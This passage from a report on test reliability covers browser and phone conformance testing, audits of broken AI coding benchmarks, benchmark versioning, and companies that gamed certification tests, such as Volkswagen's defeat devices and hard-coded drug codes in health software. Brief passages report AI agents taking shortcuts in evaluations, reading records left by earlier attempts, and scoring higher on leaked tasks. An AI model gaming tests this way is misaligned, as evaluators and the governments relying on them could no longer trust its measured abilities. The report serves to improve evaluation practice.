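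Work on the tests continues after release. In 2008, the 3GPP partners budgeted about 90 person-months a year to develop and maintain some 1,000 phone tests, with a new delivery every three weeks. That is roughly two working days per test per year. Member companies contributed a third of this labour for free.

### When a browser maker disputes a test

Browser makers do much of their checking after release, in public. Their shared tests are on GitHub, where an engineer who thinks a test is wrong can report it or propose a correction. Another contributor reviews the proposal against the text of the web standard. If the text is unclear, the dispute goes to the group that writes the standard, which may change the standard instead of the test. Robin Berjon, who has worked on browser testing, argues in *Measuring What Matters* that testers who wait for a finished specification start too late.

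A successful challenge changes the test for every browser instead of exempting the one whose maker complained, and all the browsers get a new result after the next automatic run. The weak point is the reviewer, who may work for the same company as the engineer who challenged the test. But rivals can object afterwards, and they have good reason to check the change, since a bad test could make their own browsers fail.

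### Two audits of coding tests

AI evaluators have found serious faults in some of their most widely used tests. One of these is SWE-bench Verified, in which a model receives a bug report from a real open-source program and has to fix the code. Hidden tests, taken from the change that originally fixed the bug, then check the model's code. OpenAI created the set in 2024 because many tasks in the original SWE-bench were faulty. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

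OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what those reviewers missed. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair need not have. For example, one task asked for an improvement to a program that draws diagrams of code, but its tests rejected any repair without a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the instructions. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the instructions had left out. One of these tasks came from a change that had fixed three faults, but the instructions described only one.

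The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 tasks make up 16.4 percent of the full set, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks. The audit also missed any test so loose that it accepts wrong repairs, if o3 passed it every time, as it probably did.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In a parallel review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent and withdrew its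 recommendation.

The best model on SWE-bench Pro had passed 587 tasks, or 80.3 percent, although the engineers' count left only 482 that might be sound. At least 105 of the passes must therefore have been on tasks that the engineers considered broken, so broken tasks did not put a ceiling on the score. Tests that were too loose can explain up to 69 of these passes, because the engineers chose looseness as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other 36 or more, the model met requirements that the instructions had omitted or misstated, perhaps by guessing well or because it had seen the original code.

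### Scoring rules that punish the right answer

A bad scoring rule can distort a result even more. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. A researcher at the company then found that the scoring program rejected "96.12" when the answer on file was "96.124991…". Some instructions were also ambiguous, and some calculations involved chance, so nobody could have reproduced their exact results. After repairs, and with a less restrictive agent set-up, the model scored 95 percent. The two scores don't show how much of the increase came from each change.

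METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had tasks in which agents were instructed to reach a certain score but got credit only for exceeding it. Models that followed the instructions therefore did worse than models that ignored them. An error like this can change how the models rank as well as their scores.

Rules can also be too generous. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound test of an agent. The agent must succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the evaluator wants to measure, and it must get a positive score if and only if it succeeds. τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, includes some requests the agent should recognise as impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned nothing passed these tasks, although it could neither look up a ticket nor understand the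 rules.

### How much computer the agent gets

The machine an agent runs on can change its score even when the task and the scoring are correct. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings. Under the strictest, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources.

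| Resource limit | Tasks that the infrastructure broke | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No change beyond chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Above that, they made the tasks easier. Infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so most of the gain did not come from avoided crashes. On one statistical task, for instance, some models began by installing a large collection of standard software, which used up the memory under a tight limit, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less.

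An evaluator may reasonably test an agent on a small computer or a large one, but the report has to state which. Anthropic recommends that evaluators guarantee each task a certain amount of computing resources and set a higher limit at which the system stops it. They should choose the two levels so that the scores at each differ by no more than chance. Anthropic also advises readers to distrust gaps of less than 3 points between models until they know that the settings matched. Extra memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times as much raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten runs each.

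Anthropic noticed, but did not formally measure, that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when its servers were busy. A developer can reserve machines for its own tests, but an outside evaluator usually has to share them with other users. Running the test at several times on several days would at least average out some of the variation.

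Test environments can also break over time. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported repairs to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Nine had relied on something outside the test, such as online software, that had since changed, so a check before release could not have found the problem. Eight had too few resources for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that did not match their tests, including one that asked for a query in one database language and expected the output of another. The score of Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's own coding agent, rose by 12.1 percentage points after the repairs, according to Snorkel AI, a data company that helped with them.

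### Four kinds of fault

| Fault | Example | Usual effect | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | An exact figure for a calculation that involves chance | Correct work fails | Have a second expert solve the task |
| Test too narrow | A function name missing from the instructions | Correct work fails | Try a correct solution built in another way |
| Test too loose | A pass for an agent that returns nothing | Wrong work passes | Try a solution that is wrong on purpose |
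| Broken environment | Too little memory, or online software that has changed | Correct work fails | Rerun a correct solution regularly |

A broken environment can also help the agent. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading records left by earlier attempts. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reran a multilingual version of SWE-bench with the program's history hidden and internet access restricted. The results differed from the standard score by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 but by 9.1 points for Opus 4.8 Max, so such leaks can distort comparisons between models.

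### Checking an AI test before use

If an institute has written 100 tasks in which an agent must repair a faulty program, it can check them much as ETSI checks its phone tests, using prepared solutions instead of phones.

For each task, an engineer writes a correct solution and runs it through the complete harness. Anthropic recommends this because it proves that the task is solvable and that the scoring program accepts a correct solution. One correct solution is not enough, because tests can be fitted too closely to it. Every SWE-bench task comes with the original developers' repair, and many of the tests were too narrow for this reason. The institute should therefore get a second solution from an engineer who has seen only the instructions. If that solution fails, either the engineer made a mistake or the tests require something that the instructions don't mention.

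The institute also needs a wrong solution to each task, and the most useful kind is nearly right. If a program should reject both empty passwords and very long ones, the engineer can write a repair that rejects only the empty ones. A test that accepts this repair is too loose. The institute can also run an agent that does nothing, which should score zero. This is a cruder check, but running it on all 100 tasks takes almost no money. Where doing nothing is part of the right answer, as with the non-refundable ticket, the institute can require an explanation to the customer or add a similar task in which the agent can do what the customer asks.

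The next step is to add a second harness. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen harnesses and reports that scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 points. The institute should compare the two harnesses on the prepared solutions before it tries a model. Because the solutions do not change between runs, a difference in verdicts points to the harnesses.

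After that, the institute can run a pilot with real models and read the transcripts. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results, used such a pilot and found that the agents were taking shortcuts. The researchers then kept the final test data away from the agent being tested and gave the scoring to a separate agent. They also had another agent check every transcript for gaming, after comparing its judgements with people's.

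Tasks that no model solves are a good place to start reading. When a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, Anthropic considers a broken task more likely than a weak model. The institute should also read some tasks that every model passes, since their tests may be too loose, and a random sample of the rest. Even if 30 randomly chosen tasks all turn out to be sound, the institute can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about one in ten of all its tasks are broken.

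### The cost of checking

Human review takes the most work. Five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspect tasks in SWE-bench Pro, for a total of 1,430 reviews. If each took an hour, that would be about 36 weeks of work for one person, and the reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged.

AI agents can do much of this more cheaply, but they miss things. In the same audit, the agents and their human supervisor identified loose tests as the problem in 4.1 percent of the benchmark, less than half the engineers' figure. An agent may also misread a task in the same way as the model the institute wants to test. It makes sense to let agents screen every task and pay people to check a random sample of those the agents cleared, since otherwise nobody learns how much the screening missed.

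An institute with little money could start with the correct solutions and the do-nothing agent, since neither needs a panel of reviewers. ETSI's 40 percent is an upper figure for a different kind of test, but it is still a good reason to budget for more than writing the tasks.

### Developers who challenge only their failures

Some faults will survive all this, so evaluators also need a way for others to report them. Anyone can report a fault in Terminal-Bench, and its maintainers decide in public whether each report is valid. They say they repaired 19 tasks and removed eight for a later version.

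Developers are well placed to find faults in tests because they study their models' failures closely, but they have much less reason to study the passes. Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound tasks, ten that reject every answer and ten that accept every answer. A model that can really solve 60 percent of sound tasks passes 48 of them and all ten that accept every answer, so it scores 58 percent. Its developer complains about the ten that reject every answer, and the evaluator removes them, which raises the score to 58 out of 90, or 64 percent. The complaints were all justified, but the score is now further from 60 percent because the two kinds of fault had nearly cancelled out. Also removing the ten tasks that accept every answer would give 48 out of 80, which is 60 percent.

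Terminal-Bench offers some reassurance. Work by Z.AI, a Chinese model developer, contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs in the earlier revision, but a model from Anthropic gained the most. Still, developers are closely involved throughout. OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.AI and SpaceX's AI division help to pay for the leaderboard runs, and an Anthropic engineer devised the method for setting the resource limits and ran the experiments. The maintainers later removed eight tasks, two of them because models refused to do them, which probably helps the models that refused those two most often.

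An evaluator can limit the bias by accepting a complaint only if it identifies a mismatch between the instructions and the scoring. The reviewer should not know which models failed the task. For every failed task that a developer challenges, the evaluator could also audit a randomly chosen task that the developer's model passed. The evaluator should apply any correction to all the models and publish the scores from before and after it. If the tasks are secret, a neutral expert can inspect them on the developer's behalf.

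In tests of dangerous capabilities, developers have the opposite incentive. A developer that wants to release a model benefits when the model fails to break into a practice network, and has little reason to point out that the network was down. Its complaints will tend to concern tasks the model passed. The evaluator therefore has to look for broken tasks among the failures itself, starting by checking that each task's prepared solution works.

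## Keeping results comparable while tests and systems change

Each repair to a test slightly changes what its scores measure, and the products being tested change too. Browser makers deal with this by keeping two sets of tests. One is the full web-platform-tests collection, which engineers change every day. The other is a much smaller selection from it, which the browser makers agree on once a year for a project called Interop.

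### A collection that keeps growing

Under W3C's *Testing policy*, anyone who changes a requirement in a web standard should normally submit a matching change to the tests or explain why none is needed. Browser engineers also add tests as they work, and Chromium's *web platform tests* says that changes to Chromium's copy of the tests go to the shared collection automatically. Servo (2023), the project behind a smaller browser engine, reported that the collection had over 52,000 tests and nearly two million subtests (the individual checks within a test) in July 2023.

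The constant additions keep the tests close to the standards but make the overall pass rate a poor measure of progress. If a browser passes 90 of 100 tests and engineers add ten for a feature it lacks, its pass rate falls to 82 percent even though the browser has not changed.

### How Interop chooses what to track

Interop began as Compat 2021, took its present name in 2022, and has a separate dashboard for each year, as the software developer Willison notes. Its members are Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Igalia, a company that works on several browser engines. They look for features that have a stable standard and good tests but work differently, or not at all, in some browsers. Anyone can propose a feature.

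The Interop Project's *Proposal for Interop 2024 Process* describes four rounds of selection:

1. The members remove proposals that are too vague, that automated tools cannot test, or that already work everywhere.
2. Each member nominates up to 40 of the rest, and any proposal without a nomination drops out.
3. Each member ranks the remaining proposals. If *X* proposals remain, the one in place *Y* gets *X* + 1 − *Y* points.
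4. The members agree on how many of the top proposals their engineers can handle.

For example, suppose six members rank the 20 remaining proposals. If five members rank a proposal 1st, 5th, 9th, 14th and 20th, and the sixth leaves it off, it gets 20 + 16 + 12 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 56 points. The rankings are confidential, but Kardell (2024), in *Improving the WPT Dashboard*, reports that the six organisations then involved had no first choice in common.

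A member's objection can also eliminate a proposal. In an Igalia podcast, Kardell and Meyer confirm that some proposals fail because a browser maker refused to build the feature. A high Interop score therefore covers features that every maker had agreed to work on. That suits a project meant to coordinate engineering work, but an AI evaluator could not give developers the same veto, because they could use it to exclude the risks they least want tested.

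For 2026, the members chose 20 areas, covering 33 of more than 150 proposals, according to Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026*. They also chose four "investigations" into important features that they cannot yet test properly, including JPEG XL, an image format with too few browser tests. Selection for 2027 is now under way, with about 150 proposals, roughly ten times as many as the teams can accept. In *My Interop 2027 Rankings*, Meyer (2026), who votes on Igalia's behalf, expects to vote against some of his own favourite proposals.

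### Four browsers that each pass 90 percent

Each browser gets a score for every area. If a browser passes seven of a test's ten subtests, the test counts as 0.7 of a pass. WebKit's *Announcing Interop 2026*, from the team behind Safari's engine, states that four of the 20 areas make up 20 percent of the score, which implies that all areas have equal weight. One of those four covers a single new method for reading records from a browser's database, yet it makes up 5 percent of the score, as much as the area for WebRTC, the technology behind browser video calls.

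The project also publishes a combined score, which Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2025* defines as the percentage of tests that pass in all the major engines. This score matters most to web developers, who need a feature to work for every visitor. The browsers' separate scores aren't enough to calculate it. Suppose four browsers take the same 100 tests and each passes 90. The combined score is 90% if they all fail the same ten tests, but 60% if no two browsers fail the same test.

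| How the failures overlap | Tests that all four browsers pass |
|---|---|
| All four fail the same ten tests | 90 |
| Each browser's failures are independent of the others' | About 66 |
| No two browsers fail the same test | 60 |

The combined score cannot be higher than the lowest single score. It cannot be lower than zero, or than 100 minus the sum of the browsers' failure percentages. Kardell points out that three browsers could each pass half the tests and still have no test that all three pass.

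On 3 September 2025, the test versions of Chrome and Edge scored 92, Firefox 88 and Safari 76, according to web.dev's *Make your proposals for Interop 2026* (2025). The combined score was 63. It could not have been higher than Safari's 76 or, because the failure percentages add up to 52, lower than 48. Chrome and Edge use the same engine and probably failed mostly the same tests. If their failures were identical, the minimum would rise to 56.

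The same arithmetic applies to two institutes that test the same AI model. If both report that it solved 70 of 100 tasks, their verdicts may still differ on as many as 60 of them. The institutes should therefore also publish how many tasks their verdicts agree on.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Mozilla reports that the combined browser score in Interop 2025 rose from 25 to 95 over the year. WebKit's *Interop 2025* reports a rise from 29 to 97 for the same 19 areas, because it counts experimental browsers, which are early builds released for testing. Mozilla's figures are probably for released browsers. The year before, Mozilla gave both scores, 95 percent for released browsers and over 97 percent for early builds. Neither company made a mistake, but a reader who compared Mozilla's starting score with WebKit's final one would find a rise of 72 points, when Mozilla's own figures show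 70 and WebKit's show 68.

Comparing different years is much more misleading. The combined score for released browsers was 95 at the end of the 2024 round, and the 2025 round began at 25. The score dropped because the members had replaced most of the finished areas with features that some browsers lacked, not because the browsers had got worse.

web.dev's *Submit your proposals for Interop 2027* reports that on 3 September 2026 the experimental versions of Chrome and Edge had reached 98, Firefox 96 and Safari 92. It gives no combined score, but that score must have been between 84 and 92. All four browsers were closer to 100 than on the same day in 2025. This doesn't show that engineers worked faster in 2026, because the areas tested were different and may have been easier.

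### Changing the tests in the middle of a round

Interop selects its tests by labelling them in the full collection, so an engineer who edits a labelled test also changes the Interop score. This happened in 2023, when engineers edited several test files for web addresses after the round had started and added subtests that some browsers failed. One edit covered a new feature that was not in the plan.

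In *Unreviewed scope increase in URL since Interop 2023 launch*, a public discussion on GitHub, the engineer responsible for the edits said the wider scope was unintended. The Firefox team was reluctant to accept new features before the next round. The project's software could not exclude individual subtests, so the engineers considered which whole files to remove. With support from the Firefox and Safari teams, they took some off the Interop list. They kept one that tested how browsers read an address, because a fix for Chrome was already on its way.

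The project now has a web-platform-tests issue type for proposals to add or remove tests in an Interop area. In *Avoid unintended scope changes to active focus areas*, engineers also considered an automatic check, but one warned that it would rely on outside data and could break the project's other checks. Reviewing every edit would be slow, and a participant in *Document test change proposal principles* argued against applying the full procedure to all of them, since most edits made without it had been uncontroversial.

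Larger corrections can wait for the next round. During 2025, browser makers found problems in the standard and the tests for anchor positioning, which lets a web page attach one element, such as a tooltip, to another. Mozilla explains that the fixes for some areas came too late for the 2025 score, so the members carried those areas over to 2026. They make up five of that year's 20 areas. According to web.dev's *Interop 2026* (2026), the anchor positioning area uses only the 2025 tests, which makes its results easier to compare across the two years.

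AI evaluators could use the same arrangement. They would repair tasks in a working collection at any time but freeze a selection for each round. If they found a broken task during a round, they could remove it for every model and recalculate all the scores from the logs, without rerunning any model. The repaired task would enter the next round. An evaluator who repaired a task and reran only the newest model would be ranking models on two different tests.

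### Trial and final versions of a health profile

IHE changes its specifications less often and labels how settled they are. It first publishes a profile for trial implementation, so that companies can build and test products while the text may still change, and later declares it final. A profile that isn't final doesn't qualify for the lighter "supportive" tests, even if companies have used it for years.

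IHE keeps less careful track of the products. A company can copy a system's registration from one connectathon to the next but not its test results, so testing starts over at each event. IHE-Europe explains that the published results list the company, profile and role, but not the product or its version. A hospital therefore cannot tell from them whether the release it wants to buy is the one that passed. To find out which profiles a specific release supports, it needs the maker's integration statement, but a company can publish one without ever attending a connectathon.

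In the United States, certified health software must follow particular versions of standards, and regulations take a long time to update. The federal Standards Version Advancement Process therefore lets software makers move voluntarily to newer versions that the government has approved. But two certified products may then follow different versions of the same standard, so buyers need to know which version each one uses.

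### Which version of the AI test?

AI benchmarks also have versions, which their publishers handle differently. MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models, publishes results in numbered rounds, much like Interop. Each edition of ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning puzzles, has different tasks, so scores from different editions cannot be compared directly. METR has changed the set of tasks it uses to estimate how long a job AI agents can complete. Terminal-Bench's maintainers left most of its tasks unchanged and repaired the rest.

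In the institutes' joint exercises, changing the harness or the temperature changed scores on the same tasks. A score of 70 percent is therefore hard to interpret unless the report identifies the harness, the exact model and the settings, as well as the version of the test.

Most public results leave out such details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and checked each combination for the minimum information needed to repeat the test. Of these combinations, 96.5 percent lacked at least one item, 95.6 percent lacked the maximum reply length, and 93.9 percent lacked the temperature. For agents, the minimum also included the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and every result lacked both.

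Outside evaluators reported more of the basic details than developers did, but still few. Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and somebody else for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of those details and the developers none. Some of the missing information may exist in papers or logs that the database did not capture, so the figures reflect what a reader can find, which may be less than evaluators recorded. But the details were a modest minimum that left out the hardware and the random seed, a number that lets someone repeat the same random choices.

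The gaps make disagreements hard to explain. Only 1.8 percent of the pairs had results from more than one party. Where different organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of these differences may be random. But without the settings, nobody can tell which differences are random and which come from different methods.

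Unclear names also make results hard to compare. The study found the same model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and only the second name identifies a dated release. It also traced a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to one part of a smaller benchmark called MATH-500. The study proposes giving each score a full path that names the family of benchmarks, any collection it belongs to, the benchmark, the part of it and the scoring rule. An evaluator could add the version number and date of the test with little extra work.

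### Linking an old version to a new one

A new version need not make the old scores useless. An evaluator can connect the two by running the same models on both.

Suppose Model A solved 60 percent of the tasks in the old version of a test and 40 percent in the new one. Model B came out later and took only the new version, solving 55 percent. B's score is lower than A's score on the old version, but 15 points higher than A's on the new one.

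The evaluator may also want to estimate how B would have done on the old version. The estimate can use odds, the number of successes for each failure, because adding 20 points to every score can produce impossible results. B would get 75 percent, but a model with 85 percent would get 105. A's odds were 1.5 (60 to 40) on the old version and 0.667 (40 to 60) on the new one, so the old version was easier by a factor of 2.25.

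| | New version | Odds | Odds × 2.25 | Estimate for old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 55% | 1.22 | 2.75 | 73% |
| A stronger model | 85% | 5.67 | 12.75 | 93% |

This assumes that the revision changed the odds by the same factor for every model. The evaluator can check that assumption with another model. If Model C scored 80 percent on the old version, it should score 64 percent on the new one. A result close to that supports the link. If C scores 45 percent, the two versions probably test partly different skills, and no single factor can convert scores from one version to the other.

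When the old models are no longer available, the evaluator can keep some old tasks in the new version instead. Suppose the versions share 40 tasks, of which A solved 20 and B solves 28. The evaluator can compare the models on those tasks and use B's results to estimate how much harder the new tasks are. With so few shared tasks, the comparison is rough. If the two sets of results were independent, the difference of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 21 points. Comparing the models task by task would usually narrow that margin.

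Common tasks no longer link results once they become too easy. If A and B both solve all 40, those tasks cannot show which model is better or by how much. The estimate is also unstable just below the maximum, because a model that solves 39 of 40 has 39-to-1 odds of success, and one more failure cuts them to 19 to 1.

Leaked tasks are worse, because they produce a precise but wrong answer. Suppose the old and new tasks are equally hard, and B would normally solve 60 percent of each. The old tasks are in B's training data, so it solves 90 percent of them. Its odds of success are then 9 to 1 on the old tasks and 1.5 to 1 on the new ones, and the evaluator concludes that the new tasks are six times harder. Another model, with no leaked answers, then solves 60 percent of the new tasks. The evaluator estimates that it would have solved 90 percent of the old ones, when the correct figure is 60 percent.

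An older model can expose this error if it was trained before the tasks were published. If it does equally well on the common tasks and the new ones, the two sets are probably equally hard for a model that hasn't seen the answers, which makes B's advantage on the common tasks suspicious. Copies of a few open-weight models are worth keeping for this purpose, because no provider can withdraw them. They need to cover a range of ability, because a model that fails every task in a much harder edition provides no link either.

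### When a hosted model changes without notice

A tester can store a telephone and test the same device again a year later, but a hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and the provider can replace the model, its system prompt or its filters without changing the name. Under ETSI's rule, a modified product loses its qualified status. Applied to hosted models, the rule would require a new test after each change, but an outside evaluator may not know that anything has changed.

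Browser makers avoid the problem by running the tests all the time. Automated systems repeat the selected Interop tests throughout the year, and Servo uses the full collection to catch regressions, which are features that worked before a change and fail after it. This is practical because browser tests take few resources and seldom need a person to judge the result. A full evaluation of an AI model can need thousands of long runs, and sometimes experts to read the output.

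Evaluators could run a short regression set every week, and a year of these checks can take less compute than one more full evaluation. For example, a full evaluation of 600 tasks with ten runs each takes 6,000 runs, while a weekly set of 50 tasks with two runs each takes 100 runs a week, or 5,200 a year. This comparison assumes the tasks are of similar length.

The short set will miss some small changes. If an update breaks 30 of the 600 tasks, a random set of 50 has a 93 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the update breaks only six, the chance falls to 41 percent. Results also vary between runs of an unchanged model. If the evaluator sets the alarm to go off in 5 percent of checks on an unchanged model, weekly checks will produce two or three false alarms a year, and daily checks about 18.

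The evaluator can do better by choosing the tasks deliberately. Tasks the model passed in all ten original runs are good for detecting a decline, because even one failure is unusual. Tasks it failed every time can show a new ability, and detecting one matters more in tests of dangerous capabilities. The evaluator should also run an open-weight model through the same harness each week. If its results shift at the same time as the hosted model's, the cause is probably the harness or the test machines.

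The provider's servers receive the questions in the short weekly check, so the evaluator should replace some of those questions regularly and keep the rest of the full test out of the weekly checks. A good weekly result is some evidence that the old score still applies, but it is not a new score. The evaluator should repeat the full evaluation when the provider announces a new version, when an alarm recurs in a second run, or when a government is about to rely on the result. Each published score should carry the dates of the last full evaluation and the last weekly check.

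## Products that passed their tests without meeting the requirement

Most failures in interoperability testing are honest mistakes, made when an engineer misreads the standard or a test writer leaves something out. But a company can also game a test by raising the result without giving the product the ability the test is meant to measure. Much of the evidence on health software comes from lawsuits by the US government. The companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

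### Sixteen drug codes

From 2011, the US government paid doctors to use electronic health records. A doctor could receive up to $43,720 over five years from Medicare, which mainly insures older people, or $63,750 from Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. The software had to have a government-approved certificate, and according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2017), a company whose software lacked one could not compete.

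To get the certificate, software had to send prescriptions using RxNorm, a standard vocabulary with a separate code for each drug, form and dose. The testers followed a published script, so companies could learn which 16 drugs they would have to prescribe.

According to the US Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, filed in May 2017, the software company eClinicalWorks typed the codes for those 16 drugs into its software instead of connecting it to the full database. The certifier approved the software in July 2013. It retested the software with the same 16 codes in May 2015, and the software passed again.

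The complaint alleges that the software sent other kinds of codes in doctors' offices. A business partner warned eClinicalWorks in 2014 and 2015 that some prescriptions described one drug but carried the code for another. The company acknowledged in a 2016 safety notice to customers that incorrect codes could lead a pharmacy to dispense the wrong drug or strength.

Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had helped doctors install the product, began the case by suing on the government's behalf in May 2015, the same month as the second test. According to Ropes & Gray, his suit complained of faults such as a failure to display information about patients' medicines, and the Justice Department then expanded the complaint. In December 2016, after learning of the investigation, eClinicalWorks told the health department that it had not sent RxNorm codes before August 2016.

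The certifier did catch one failure in spring 2015, when it concluded that the software did not meet the requirements for exporting patients' records, which included exporting all of them in a single batch. But it could not have found the missing drug codes with a test that covered only the 16 codes in the software.

eClinicalWorks and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims*. The settlement also covered alleged payments to customers who recommended the product. The company and three of its founders were jointly liable for almost all of the money, and the developer in charge of the drug codes paid $50,000. Delaney received about $30 million.

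Ropes & Gray thought the complaint read more like "hyper-technical critiques" of a complicated program than a description of fraud. That objection is fair for some of the allegations, such as errors in the log of users' actions, since any large program has bugs. It is much weaker for the drug codes because, if the allegation is correct, somebody chose exactly the 16 codes that the test required.

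### A version made only for the test

The US Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2023) concerns a certification test that NextGen, another maker of health records software, took in February 2013. It alleges that the company's main product lacked several required functions and that, to save time, NextGen put them into a temporary version of an add-on, which it built for the test and never intended to sell. It also alleges that NextGen left the add-on off a standard form that asked for any additional software used in testing.

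The complaint quotes employees who called this approach "smoke & mirrors" and wrote that the product "was always hacked to pass". NextGen's leaders argued that they could use a temporary add-on because they had submitted only the main product for certification. But the main product could not record a patient's vital signs as required. NextGen later released a version of the add-on that could, though it sometimes badly miscalculated body mass index.

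Three later versions of the product received certificates without any testing. The rules allowed this because NextGen declared that none of its changes had harmed the certified functions, which could be true even if the product had never had those functions. The company also did not keep the temporary add-on, so investigators could not establish exactly what the add-on had done during the test.

Two nurses who used the software in South Carolina's prison system sued in November 2018, more than five years after the test. NextGen agreed in 2023 to pay $31 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million*, and the nurses received $5.58 million. The settlement also covered allegations that NextGen paid for recommendations.

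A third company, Greenway, agreed to pay $57.25 million in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million to Settle False Claims* alleges that Greenway modified the software it ran in the test to make the certifier believe the product could use the required medical vocabulary. The complaint, as summarised by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, alleges that Greenway wrote the answers to the public test scripts into its software to be among the first companies certified. The government also alleged that an earlier version miscalculated how often doctors gave patients a summary of their visit, and that Greenway left the error in place because correcting it would have cost its customers their payments.

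### What changed in health software certification

The eClinicalWorks and Greenway settlements each required the company to hire an outside organisation to review its software quality controls for five years. Customers could also get updated software for free and move their data to a competitor without penalty. The Justice Department's announcements mention no change to the test itself.

*Permenter v. eClinical Works LLC* (US District Court for the Middle District of Georgia) explains that under the 2015 edition of the certification requirements, developers no longer had to take a test for some functions and could instead declare that their software complied. But they had to report relevant changes every quarter, keep records of complaints and correct any faults that the certifier found. The government could review a product directly and suspend or withdraw its certificate.

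That court order comes from another suit against eClinicalWorks. Three computer specialists, whose company supports about 200 medical providers, accuse eClinicalWorks of fraudulently obtaining a certificate under the 2015 edition. In 2025 the court rejected part of eClinicalWorks' request to decide the case without a trial.

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's case is clearer because the company admitted what it had done. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 diesel cars sold in the United States contained software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

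Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's explanation that the software recognised a test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The official test always followed the same procedure, so these four measurements were enough to identify it.

Two further testing programmes missed the problem after the cars went on sale. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that manufacturers had to test cars already in use, and that the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. The EPA could in principle have picked any affected car from the street, but a standard laboratory test would have switched the emissions controls on.

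Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the high emissions by testing cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had commissioned them to study two Volkswagens and a BMW. Some of the cars far exceeded the limits, but the BMW was able to meet them, which showed that a diesel car could comply. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem that it said a voluntary recall would fix. It admitted to the test-detecting software in September 2015, after the EPA and the California Air Resources Board demanded an explanation, according to the board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

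The company later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. It paid another $1.5 billion to resolve civil claims, in addition to settlements worth billions over the cars.

Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that, a week after formally accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers it was adding checks for such software to its own tests. These checks work only if manufacturers cannot predict them. The agency could have started much earlier. Yacobucci lists similar accusations against car makers going back to 1973, when Volkswagen was among those accused. He also notes that the European system, which relied more on government testing before sale, missed the software too.

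### A compiler tuned to one program

Computer makers compete on benchmarks from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body. Its CPU 2017 suites measure how fast a computer runs a set of real programs. The tester supplies a compiler, which translates each program's source code into instructions for the processor. A good compiler can make many programs faster, so SPEC counts the added speed as a real improvement.

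In early 2024, SPEC added a note to thousands of results that computer makers had obtained with certain versions of Intel's compiler. One was a Dell server result published in April 2023 (SPEC, 2023). According to the note, the compiler used advance knowledge of SPEC's code and data to speed up one program in a way that would help few other programs. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* reports more than 2,600 such notes. SPEC's own wording is milder than that headline, and although it stopped publishing results that use the optimisation, it left the existing ones in its database "for historical reference".

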